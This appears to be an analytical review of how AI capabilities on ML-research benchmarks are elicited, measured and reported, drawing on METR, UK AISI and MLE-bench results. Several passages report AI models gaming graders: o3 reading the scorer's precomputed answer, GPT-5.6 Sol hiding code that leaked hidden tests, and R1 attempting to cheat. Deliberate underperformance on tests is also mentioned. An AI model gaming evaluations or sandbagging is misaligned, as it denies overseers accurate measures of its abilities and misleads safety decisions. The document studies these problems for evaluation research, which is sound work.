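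Selective submission could add a little more. Teams choose what to submit and when, and have an obvious reason to publish their best version, though there is no direct evidence of how often this happens. If a team tested five equally good versions, each with a standard error of 1.2 points, the highest score would be 1.4 points too high on average. That is tiny compared with the 59 points gained since October 2024, but larger than the half-point gap between ScienceFlow and AIBuildAI-2. Single runs make such small leads even less reliable. *Praxist* (2026), which describes another MLE-bench agent, notes that each of its medal rates comes from one pass through the 75 competitions and so gives no estimate of variance.

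Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that gains on that software benchmark increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark the models saw in training. The same could happen on MLE-bench, since many solutions to its competitions are public. But contamination during training can only explain gains from changing the model, so it can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 16 points with a new scaffold, unless that scaffold looked up information that the old one didn't.

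A new model can also score higher without any leaked answers if it was trained on similar tasks or if developers gradually tuned the scaffold to one benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers adjust prompts, time limits and error handling after watching their agents fail. To check for such over-tuning on CORE-Bench, they built the separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from other fields. The best agents scored close to the maximum on those tasks too, so over-tuning was probably not the main reason for their high scores.

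Finally, a developer can update a model without changing its name. The leaderboard gives an exact version date for GPT-4o but lists only "deepseek-r1" for both ML-Master and InternAgent. DeepSeek had released a revised R1 in May 2025, before either entry. If only InternAgent used the revision, some of the 7.1-point gain is due to the model. In the RE-Bench data, the revised R1 scored no higher than the original (3.6% versus 5.3%), but both scores are so low that a moderate improvement might not have shown.

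## Do these tests understate or overstate what a model can do?

A model's best score often comes months after its release, which suggests that scores measured at release are too low. But an agent can score well by exploiting the grader, or because the test's tasks are tidier than real work. The same score can therefore be lower than the model would reach with better elicitation and still higher than its success rate on the work researchers give it.

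### Why a score may be too low

Evaluators usually have days to learn how to run a new model, while its users have months. If further elicitation can only reveal more capability, the score at release is a lower bound on what the model can do. Safety decisions depend on the most a determined user could get out of the model, so an evaluator who treats that score as the model's limit could approve a dangerous model.

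METR's evaluation of o1-preview, OpenAI's new reasoning model, in September 2024 shows how much a few days of scaffold work can raise the lower bound on a model's measured ability. In METR's first scaffold, o1-preview did much worse than GPT-4o, an older and supposedly weaker model. After four days of work on the scaffold, it matched the best public model of the time.

In 2025, METR reran KernelBench, a published test of writing GPU kernels, with more effort and some basic scaffolding. The best model's kernels ran about 1.8 times as fast as the originals on average, which was better than expected from the published scores. A rerun can also include newer models, so elicitation may not account for all of the improvement.

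Few models get even four days of elicitation work. When METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, it spent roughly one workday eliciting each model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that other scaffolds might work much better than Triframe, the one it used. It was less worried about the token limit, because its preliminary analysis suggested that a higher limit would not help most of the models much.

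A light test can also lead evaluators to skip a more thorough one. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run. If they show something concerning, the institute spends another week or two on elicitation by hand. If those results are also concerning, experts may test the model for several weeks. This saves effort, but a poorly elicited model could look harmless in the automated tests and never reach the later tiers. UK AISI lists such false negatives as an open problem.

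A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, possibly because a developer or someone else trained it to. More time with ordinary prompts may not reveal this, although fine-tuning has recovered deliberately hidden abilities in experiments.

### Where this argument is weaker

Extra time spent on elicitation doesn't always raise a score by much. METR's work on prompts and tools in 2024 made no statistically significant difference. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's measurements miss much of the improvement during 2025 because it came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. But when METR tested the two products, they did no better than its own scaffolds. They may help more in ordinary use, where someone checks the agent's work.

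Evaluators sometimes have advantages over users, too. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, METR received a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought, neither of which paying users get. It also received a guide to setting up Codex.

The claim that more elicitation can only reveal more is true of the best score found so far. If *S*ᵢ is the score from method *i*, then

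max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ₊₁) ≥ max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ)

so trying one more method can't lower the maximum. It isn't true of each method on its own, since some kinds of fine-tuning and some scaffolds made models do worse. When scores are noisy, the maximum also includes some luck, which an evaluator can remove by running the winning method again on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

How much a model's best results matter depends on the danger being assessed. Someone who wants one very fast GPU kernel can make 100 attempts, time them and keep the fastest, so an evaluator should consider the best of 100. A company that wants agents to run its research can't have a person check 100 versions of every decision. To judge whether agents could take over that work, an evaluator also needs to know how often they succeed without help.

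### Why a score may be too high

Scaffold developers can inflate a score by tuning the scaffold on the same tasks they report scores for. UK AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for elicitation and testing. However, an evaluator who borrows a public scaffold may not know whether its developers tuned it on the test tasks.

Choices that a user couldn't make, such as picking the best of several attempts in hindsight, can also raise scores. In the engineering tests by Cole and colleagues, choosing among eight attempts by their visible scores gave only about half the gain of choosing in hindsight. When the visible score is noisy, an agent's apparent improvement may not be real.

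According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, giving them up to $10,000 per run to speed up a training script that people had already improved 78 times. METR checked the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 and found they were random noise. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

METR had estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each 1% improvement at this stage of the competition. An evaluator who trusted the agents' own timings would therefore have credited GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 with valuable work they hadn't done.

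Some agents cheat instead of attempting the intended task. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scorer in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, compared with less than 1% on a larger set of METR's tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, its code searched the scorer's process for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because agents there can see the scoring function, which also helps them improve their work.

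Attempts to cheat don't always succeed. METR also caught DeepSeek's revised R1 model trying to cheat on a task, but none of its cheating attempts in that evaluation earned a perfect score.

### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating had a much larger effect on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. When METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon at 50% success, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol's draft submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that described the expected answer.

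| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's data suggested before its latest update, the choice of counting rule changes the estimate as much as a year and a half of progress would.

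If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underestimate Sol, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

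Better elicitation could reduce this uncertainty. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and rerun the same tasks. If Sol then solved them without cheating, the original figure of 11.3 hours was too low.

In the meantime, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It didn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions are reasonable, but they aren't based on the time horizon that the evaluation was meant to measure.

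### METR's November 2026 update

Even without cheating, METR's older tasks had become too easy to give precise results. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. Only 19 of the tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

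Harder tasks are expensive to make. METR times programmers on its tasks and pays them at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. It might also be hard to find programmers who could leave their jobs for a month.

METR published new results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development. METR kept its basic method of rating a task's difficulty by how long people take, but added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review.

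Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

This pattern fits the way developers train reasoning models, using problems whose answers a program can check. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, raised the same concern about its finding that progress had sped up since 2024, because its measures came mainly from programming and mathematics.

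The failures on judgment tasks could partly reflect poor elicitation. A scaffold can't improve an evaluation design by trying 50 versions and keeping the best-scoring one, because there is no score until a researcher reads them. It could still give the model examples of good evaluations, or have a second model criticise each draft. If several teams tried these methods and METR's staff still found nothing useful, that would be much better evidence that the models themselves are limited.

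### How reliable is the trend?

Kinniment and colleagues include their own robustness checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis published nine days later, examines one source of error. METR's method treats the time people need for a task as exact, although some of these times come from only a few attempts and others are estimates because nobody completed the task.

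Including this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the models' time horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that people often fail are harder than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

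The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons because many errors affect every model in the same way. If people really need *c* times as long as METR recorded, a model's horizon *h* becomes *ch*, and

log₂(*ch*) = log₂ *c* + log₂ *h*

On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up or down by log₂ *c* and its slope stays the same.

The slope would change if the error grew with the length of the task. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks. The times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to the times for easy ones, and METR would underestimate both the newest models' horizons and the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

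The analysis also can't show whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to differences that METR itself listed when it introduced the measure. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and very few penalize mistakes. Even a stable trend on such tasks may be weak evidence of how fast agents are improving at messier work.

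### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that this difference is very large. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 on how their staff use agents, and calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some tasks were ambiguous or impossible and some of the agents' tools failed.

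For comparison, Naam uses scores on an index of many benchmarks to estimate the horizons that the same companies' models would have on METR's tasks. He gets roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons at those companies. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's extrapolated trend would predict.

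The choice of an 80% success rate makes a big difference here. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%. One can see why by fitting the kind of curve that METR uses:

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* (log₂ *H* − log₂ *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *H* / 2^(1.39/*b*). If *b* is small, *p* falls slowly, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon.

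*Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for OpenAI's agents in March and October, for two ranges of task length. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from those rates, based on task lengths of 2.8 hours for one range and 5.7 hours for the other.

| Month | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
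| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, which fits Naam's claim. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on METR's tasks. The calculation fits a curve to only two success rates, and the 80% figures are for tasks much shorter than those in the data, so only the general pattern is worth taking seriously. Agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still being unreliable at short ones.

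At 50% success, the gap between company work and METR's tasks is smaller but remains. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, a model from February, was 12 hours, more than five times the 2.2 hours implied for OpenAI's agents in October, even though those agents probably used stronger models.

### Could elicitation explain the difference?

Poor scaffolds and small budgets are unlikely to explain the short horizons at OpenAI. The company's researchers have its newest coding agents, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at public prices. METR's agents are more likely to be under-elicited, and eliciting them better would make the difference larger.

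Part of the difference comes from how people measure time. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may know the code well and finish much sooner. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would reduce the 33-fold difference at OpenAI to about threefold.

If 10% of the requests at a company fail whatever the agent does, the agent would have to succeed on 89% of the rest to succeed 80% of the time overall. With the October value of *b*, about 0.46, this would make the measured 80% horizon almost three times shorter, while the 50% horizon would shrink by less than a third. Naam has already adjusted for these failures, so we can't simply count them again, but the example shows how sensitive the result is to the size of his adjustment. He says his overall conclusions hardly depend on it.

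The quality of the instructions may matter too. A benchmark's designers describe the goal, supply the files and make sure that the task is possible, so they do some of the elicitation in advance. A busy researcher might type two sentences and leave out something that a colleague would know. An experiment could measure the effect by taking a sample of real requests at a company, rewriting a random half to the standard of a benchmark task, and running the same agent on all of them. If the rewritten requests succeeded far more often, the short horizons would be partly due to how people use agents.

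The company data is also hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate the models' progress if researchers now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

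Success rates also vary a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. A single horizon averages over these, so the result depends on how much of each kind of work staff delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

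Measuring whether agents speed up AI research might settle the matter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to do this. METR concluded that Anthropic's progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. That doesn't fit well with the idea that agents are useful only for tasks that take a few minutes.

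But progress was again measured by scores on well-specified tests, so the measurement may have the same bias as the time horizons. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

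The most likely explanation is that METR's tasks and the company data measure different things. METR's horizons are a better guide to what agents can do on well-defined tasks with a reliable check, while the company data better show how often an agent can finish a researcher's ordinary request without help. Better scaffolds might bring the two sets of results closer, but they can't remove the differences in the tasks, the instructions and the people used for comparison.

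### Margins, forecasts and repeat tests

An evaluator who expects a score to be too low can add a safety margin, which means acting before the measured score reaches the dangerous level. With time horizons, the rule could be to act when

*h* × *g* × *u* ≥ *D*

where *h* is the measured horizon, *g* is the gain expected from better elicitation before the next test, *u* allows for measurement error and *D* is the horizon considered dangerous. If *D* is 40 hours, an evaluator who expects elicitation to double the horizon and thinks the measurement could be three times too low should act at about 6.7 hours.

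Safety margins may need to allow more for measurement error than for better elicitation. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.5 times its estimate, while METR doubted that better use of Codex would more than double GPT-5's time horizon. A margin wide enough to cover every possible error would flag nearly every new model, so adding long tasks to the tests could help a safety team more than another month of work on scaffolds.

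Adding a margin for better elicitation doesn't correct a score that is too high. If an evaluator counts Sol's cheating as success and then doubles the result, the overstatement doubles too. It makes more sense to remove the cheating, retest the best set-up on new tasks, and only then allow for what better elicitation might add.

To choose *g*, an evaluator has to forecast how much a model will improve after release. Past gains are a weak guide because models on MLE-bench improved at very different rates. The evaluator's own work on the model may be more informative. If the score rose on each of the last three days of scaffold work, users will probably find further gains quickly. If a week of varied attempts didn't raise the score, a smaller margin is easier to defend. The evaluator can also record each forecast and compare it with later results to see, over several models, whether the margins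 tend to be too small.

The remaining option is to test the model again. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. UK AISI suggests retesting after specific events, such as a developer adding web search or a longer context window, or an outsider releasing a new scaffold. Events seem the better trigger for ML research tests, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole gain on MLE-bench came with one scaffold. A fixed schedule still helps catch gradual improvements that nobody announces.

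Retesting a model takes time that evaluators could spend on new ones. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements until some time after a model's release, and that it may skip some models entirely. Old models can also become hard or impossible to test. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

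An evaluator could save effort by retesting only models still in wide use, and only when a new scaffold has clearly raised another model's score. The evaluator should also rerun the old scaffold on the same tasks at the same time as the new one. Otherwise, an unannounced update to the model or a change in the test software could look like a gain from better elicitation.

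## What should be reported about elicitation effort?

To retest a model fairly, an evaluator needs a record of how the first test ran. To judge whether a low score could still rise, a reader also needs to know how hard the evaluator tried to raise it. AISI researchers write in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of work would add.

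### What published papers disclose

Outside ML research, most papers leave out even the basic settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, first appeared May 2026) searched 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluate a named language model on an applied task. The full text was available for 4,766 of these. A language model extracted the details, so the figures contain some error.

Among the full texts where each setting applied, 71.9% disclosed the prompting strategy, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on, and 5.6% disclosed whether the model had tools. Few described a scaffold. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model, although the share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3.0% for those from early 2026. Some papers named the model only as "ChatGPT". The test date would help readers work out which version that was, but only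 18.4% gave one.

The models were also out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest model available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, when a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed testing was 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Papers that state their dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the typical gap is uncertain, but both medians are positive.

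Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how much the missing settings could matter. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and reduce it to 9.9% through nine downgrades, such as removing tools. Only three of the downgrades use direct measurements from that benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The 9.9% is therefore a poor estimate of what bad elicitation alone would do to Opus 4.6.

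VERSIO-AI, a proposed 13-item reporting checklist, includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and sampling settings. These items would let a reader reconstruct the final run, but not the work that led up to it.

### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

The UK AI Security Institute summarized its elicitation protocol in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025. According to the summary, elicitation methods are often inconsistent and don't transfer well to other models or tasks, which makes it hard to build on earlier results. The protocol treats each attempt to improve elicitation as an experiment.

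The evaluator first chooses a baseline and a type of analysis. If the evaluator is testing a new prompt on MLE-bench, for example, a suitable baseline would be the same model with the old prompt, run on the same competitions with the same scaffold, hardware and time limit. If the evaluator also extended the time limit, nobody could tell which change had raised the score.

Evaluators next run a small pilot study, which can catch faults before they waste a full run. Under the protocol, they also fix glaring failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and try prompting techniques that might help. Researchers record what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments.

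The evaluator must also keep the tasks used for tuning apart from those used for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which cites AISI's protocol, recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks to explore by hand, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and other settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set until tuning is over. The Network calls tuning on the test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

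An evaluator following the Network's percentages could use three of MLE-bench's 75 competitions for exploration, 54 for tuning and 18 for the final score. Chan and colleagues instead used seven other competitions for development and all 75 for testing. A large tuning set makes it less likely that a prompt fits only a few tasks, but leaves fewer tasks for measuring the result. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

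With only 18 final competitions, it is hard to tell a real gain from luck. AISI's summary doesn't set a threshold, but a simple method is to compare the two set-ups task by task. If *dᵢ* is the new score minus the baseline score on task *i*, then

average gain = Σ *dᵢ* / *n*, with a standard error of *s* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose the new prompt wins a medal in five competitions where the baseline failed, and fails in two where the baseline won. The gain is 3/18, or 16.7 points, but its standard error is 14.6 points, so the new prompt may not be better at all. If the differences varied as much in a larger set, the evaluator would need about 55 competitions for a 16.7-point gain to reach two standard errors. Running each competition several times would also help, because it averages out some of the luck.

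AISI also uses elicitation to model malicious users with different levels of technical skill, expert knowledge and access to computing power. Evaluators should therefore report whose resources they were trying to match. A week of scaffold work might be far more than a casual user would do but far less than a well-funded group could do.

### METR's rules for dealing with failures

An agent will fail some test tasks even after careful tuning. METR (2024) gives rules for handling these failures, which evaluators sort into the three kinds shown in the table.

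| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does on a test task |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left | Fixes the cause and reruns, repairs the run and continues, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Leaves it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on development tasks and leaves any later failures |

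In a tradeoff, an easy fix for one task could cause problems on another. For instance, telling the agent to check less would save tokens on this task but might let errors through on others.

Evaluators first work on the development tasks, where they fix or patch every spurious failure. They continue until they have addressed all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five biggest causes. They run the test tasks only after this, and they explain in writing why the agent fell short on each test run without a perfect score.

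Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try to find one. A declaration that another team can show to be wrong is more informative than a general assurance that the evaluators worked hard.

METR's rules for repairing runs on the final tasks are more lenient than the International Network's. Suppose an agent solves nine of 20 test tasks, and the evaluator judges four of the failures to be spurious. Counting these as successes raises the score from 45% to 65%. The higher score may be closer to what a determined user could get, but no agent has achieved it, and another evaluator might judge only two of the failures to be spurious. A report should give both scores and explain each correction.

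The guidelines also include checks for bad elicitation. A new model shouldn't be noticeably worse than older ones at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. In METR's first test of o1-preview, in September 2024, the model did much worse than GPT-4o, which is the kind of result that should make an evaluator suspect the scaffold. If excluding or rerunning faulty runs makes the score much lower, METR regards this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

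METR had not tested the whole procedure when it published these guidelines, which it described as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". The guidelines predate widespread cheating by agents on research tests, so evaluators today would also need a rule for runs that succeed by cheating.

### Registering the plan in advance

Evaluators can still mislead readers if they decide which results to report after seeing them. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which evaluators set goals, design the evaluation and write a plan before collecting the main data. In version 1.0, they submit the plan to a repository that records the date, then run pilots and the full experiment. They may change the plan if they document the changes.

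Carro and colleagues took the idea from other sciences. Most jurisdictions require researchers to register a clinical trial's methods and analysis plan in advance, because drug developers have an incentive to hide disappointing results. AI developers have a similar incentive to publish only the benchmarks or comparisons that favour their models.

An evaluator can pre-register how the search for a prompt will work, even though nobody knows the best prompt before trying some. For example, the evaluator could plan to spend up to five working days trying at most 20 versions of the prompt, choose the version with the highest average score on the tuning tasks, and run it five times on each final task. Readers would then know how many attempts it took to find the winning version and whether the evaluator stopped early.

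In *Frontier Lag*, for example, Gringras and Salahshoor registered GPT-5.4 mini as the model that would read the papers, then switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. They listed the switch as a deviation from their plan. They also reported that the data did not support one of their hypotheses, that papers with negative conclusions test models further behind the frontier.

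### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance already covers much of what a good report would contain. According to Carro and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to conduct state-of-the-art evaluations of relevant systemic risks. The International Network says that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires these evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". For a test of research ability, the score must therefore reflect the ability being tested and apply beyond the test, and others must be able to reproduce it.

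The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls elicitation "performance optimisation" in its guidance, NIST AI 800-2. The International Network drew on that document for its three design principles of comparability, external validity and cost control, and often refers readers to it for more detail. The Network adds its own recommendation that evaluators record every change they made while tuning, including settings they later discarded, along with why they made each change and how it affected the results.

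It also asks for the company that hosted the model, since hosts can run the same model with different context lengths or lower numerical precision. Other items include the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them, and whether safeguards were on. Evaluators should keep full logs and the exact version of the code. The Network says it is an open question which items evaluators with little money should prioritise.

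Most evaluators could easily add cost to their reports. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents run by researchers at Princeton University, lists each agent's dollar cost beside its accuracy. Including cost can change which result looks better. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4's score on CORE-Bench for about 60% less. Running costs don't include the time people spent building and tuning the scaffold, so a report should give that time separately.

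### What system cards leave out

AI developers describe their own tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Carro and colleagues find that recent cards from some of the largest developers contain very little information about why the developer chose certain benchmarks, whether it tested the model on others, or whether the test data overlapped with the training data. The usual reason given for choosing a benchmark is its popularity.

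Developers also seem to be becoming less open in general. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over two releases. The transparency index covers much more than elicitation, so it doesn't show how well developers document their AI research tests.

These omissions matter most when a developer concludes that its model is below a danger threshold. Readers can't judge what the model's failures mean without knowing how many attempts it had, how many tokens it could use, and how long people worked on improving its performance.

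### One common scaffold, or the best for each model?

An evaluator comparing models can run them all in one scaffold or find the best scaffold for each. With a common scaffold, no model gets more scaffold work than another during the comparison, but scores still depend on how well each model suits that scaffold. Using the best scaffold for each model gets closer to what the models can do, but differences in the effort spent on each model's scaffold can then look like differences in ability.

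The CORE-Bench results of Nadgir and colleagues show that model comparisons can depend on whether every model uses the same scaffold. With OpenCode as the common scaffold, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well, solving 32, 32 and 33 of the 39 tasks. With the best scaffold tested for each model, they solved 35, 39 and 38, which puts Opus 4.5 slightly behind the other two.

An evaluator could choose each model's scaffold on tuning tasks and then run only that scaffold on the final tasks, so that lucky runs don't inflate the best-scaffold scores. The comparison would also be fairer if the evaluator spent the same number of working hours on each model and tried the same number of scaffold versions. This especially matters when a developer compares its own model, which its staff may have spent months learning to use, with a rival's.

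For a safety decision about one model, the best scaffold for that model is a better choice than one shared by all models, because a determined user won't stick to the shared one. For a ranking, evaluators should report scores with both if their budget allows, so that readers know whether the ranking depends on the scaffold before they choose a model.

### The costs of disclosure

Publishing the full record of an evaluation can damage the test, because the logs may contain tasks and correct solutions that a later model could learn during training. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that independent bodies keep test sets private and control who can use them. Evaluators can also publish complete logs from the development tasks and only totals from the test tasks, so that readers can see how the agent works without seeing the test answers.

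Some evaluation details could also help people misuse a model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on best practices, recommends that developers publish their tasks and methods unless doing so is dangerous, in which case they should publish a small subset and offer more to governments, auditors and other developers. It also recommends that they publish details of their elicitation or at least demonstrate that it was good.

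Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to leave out most of these details. A scaffold's prompts and code may be valuable to competitors, but the number of attempts, the token limit and the hours of staff time reveal little about how the scaffold works. A developer that wants to keep its scaffold private could still report its model's scores in both that scaffold and a public one.

Some reporting takes a lot of time, however. In 2024, Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each of 75 competitions, and nearly 1,000 of the 1,200 attempts won no medal. If an evaluator followed METR's guidelines and spent 20 minutes reading and describing each of these failed attempts, the work would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. Automated log readers could do much of it, but the International Network says that evaluators should check them against human judgements on a representative sample.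 Recording the model version, budget and staff hours, by contrast, takes a few minutes if someone does it during the evaluation.

### An example report

The table is a report on that o1-preview result, filled in from what Chan and colleagues published. The result is one of the better-documented ones on an ML research test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 16.9% medal rate on MLE-bench, 75 competitions |
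| Model | OpenAI's o1-preview |
| Dates of the runs | **Left blank** |
| Scaffold | AIDE, with changed prompts and shorter data previews |
| How they chose the scaffold | Best of three with GPT-4o, compared on the test competitions |
| Time limit | 24 hours per competition; nine hours per script |
| Tokens used | About 1.7 million input and 200,000 output per competition |
| Cost in dollars | **Left blank** |
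| Hardware | 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory, one A10 GPU |
| Help and feedback | Format checker, but no test score; no viewing of solutions online |
| Attempts and selection | Average of 16 runs; 34.1% if any of eight attempts counts |
| Development tasks | Seven separate competitions available |
| Prompt versions tried and discarded | **Left blank** |
| Staff hours spent on elicitation | **Left blank** |
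| Reasons for failure | Common problems described, but not every failed run |
| Expected gain from further elicitation | **Left blank** |

Another team could reproduce the run fairly closely from this record. Choosing the scaffold on the test competitions breaks the rule about separate tasks, but it probably did little harm, because AIDE's lead with GPT-4o was large and the choice was made without o1-preview's scores.

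The missing information about staff hours and discarded prompts matters more to anyone who wants to know how much higher o1-preview could have scored. Seven months later, another scaffold, R&D-Agent, reached 22.4% with the same model. If Chan and colleagues had reported how long they worked on the prompts and whether their last few changes still raised the score, readers in 2024 would have had some basis for predicting that gain.
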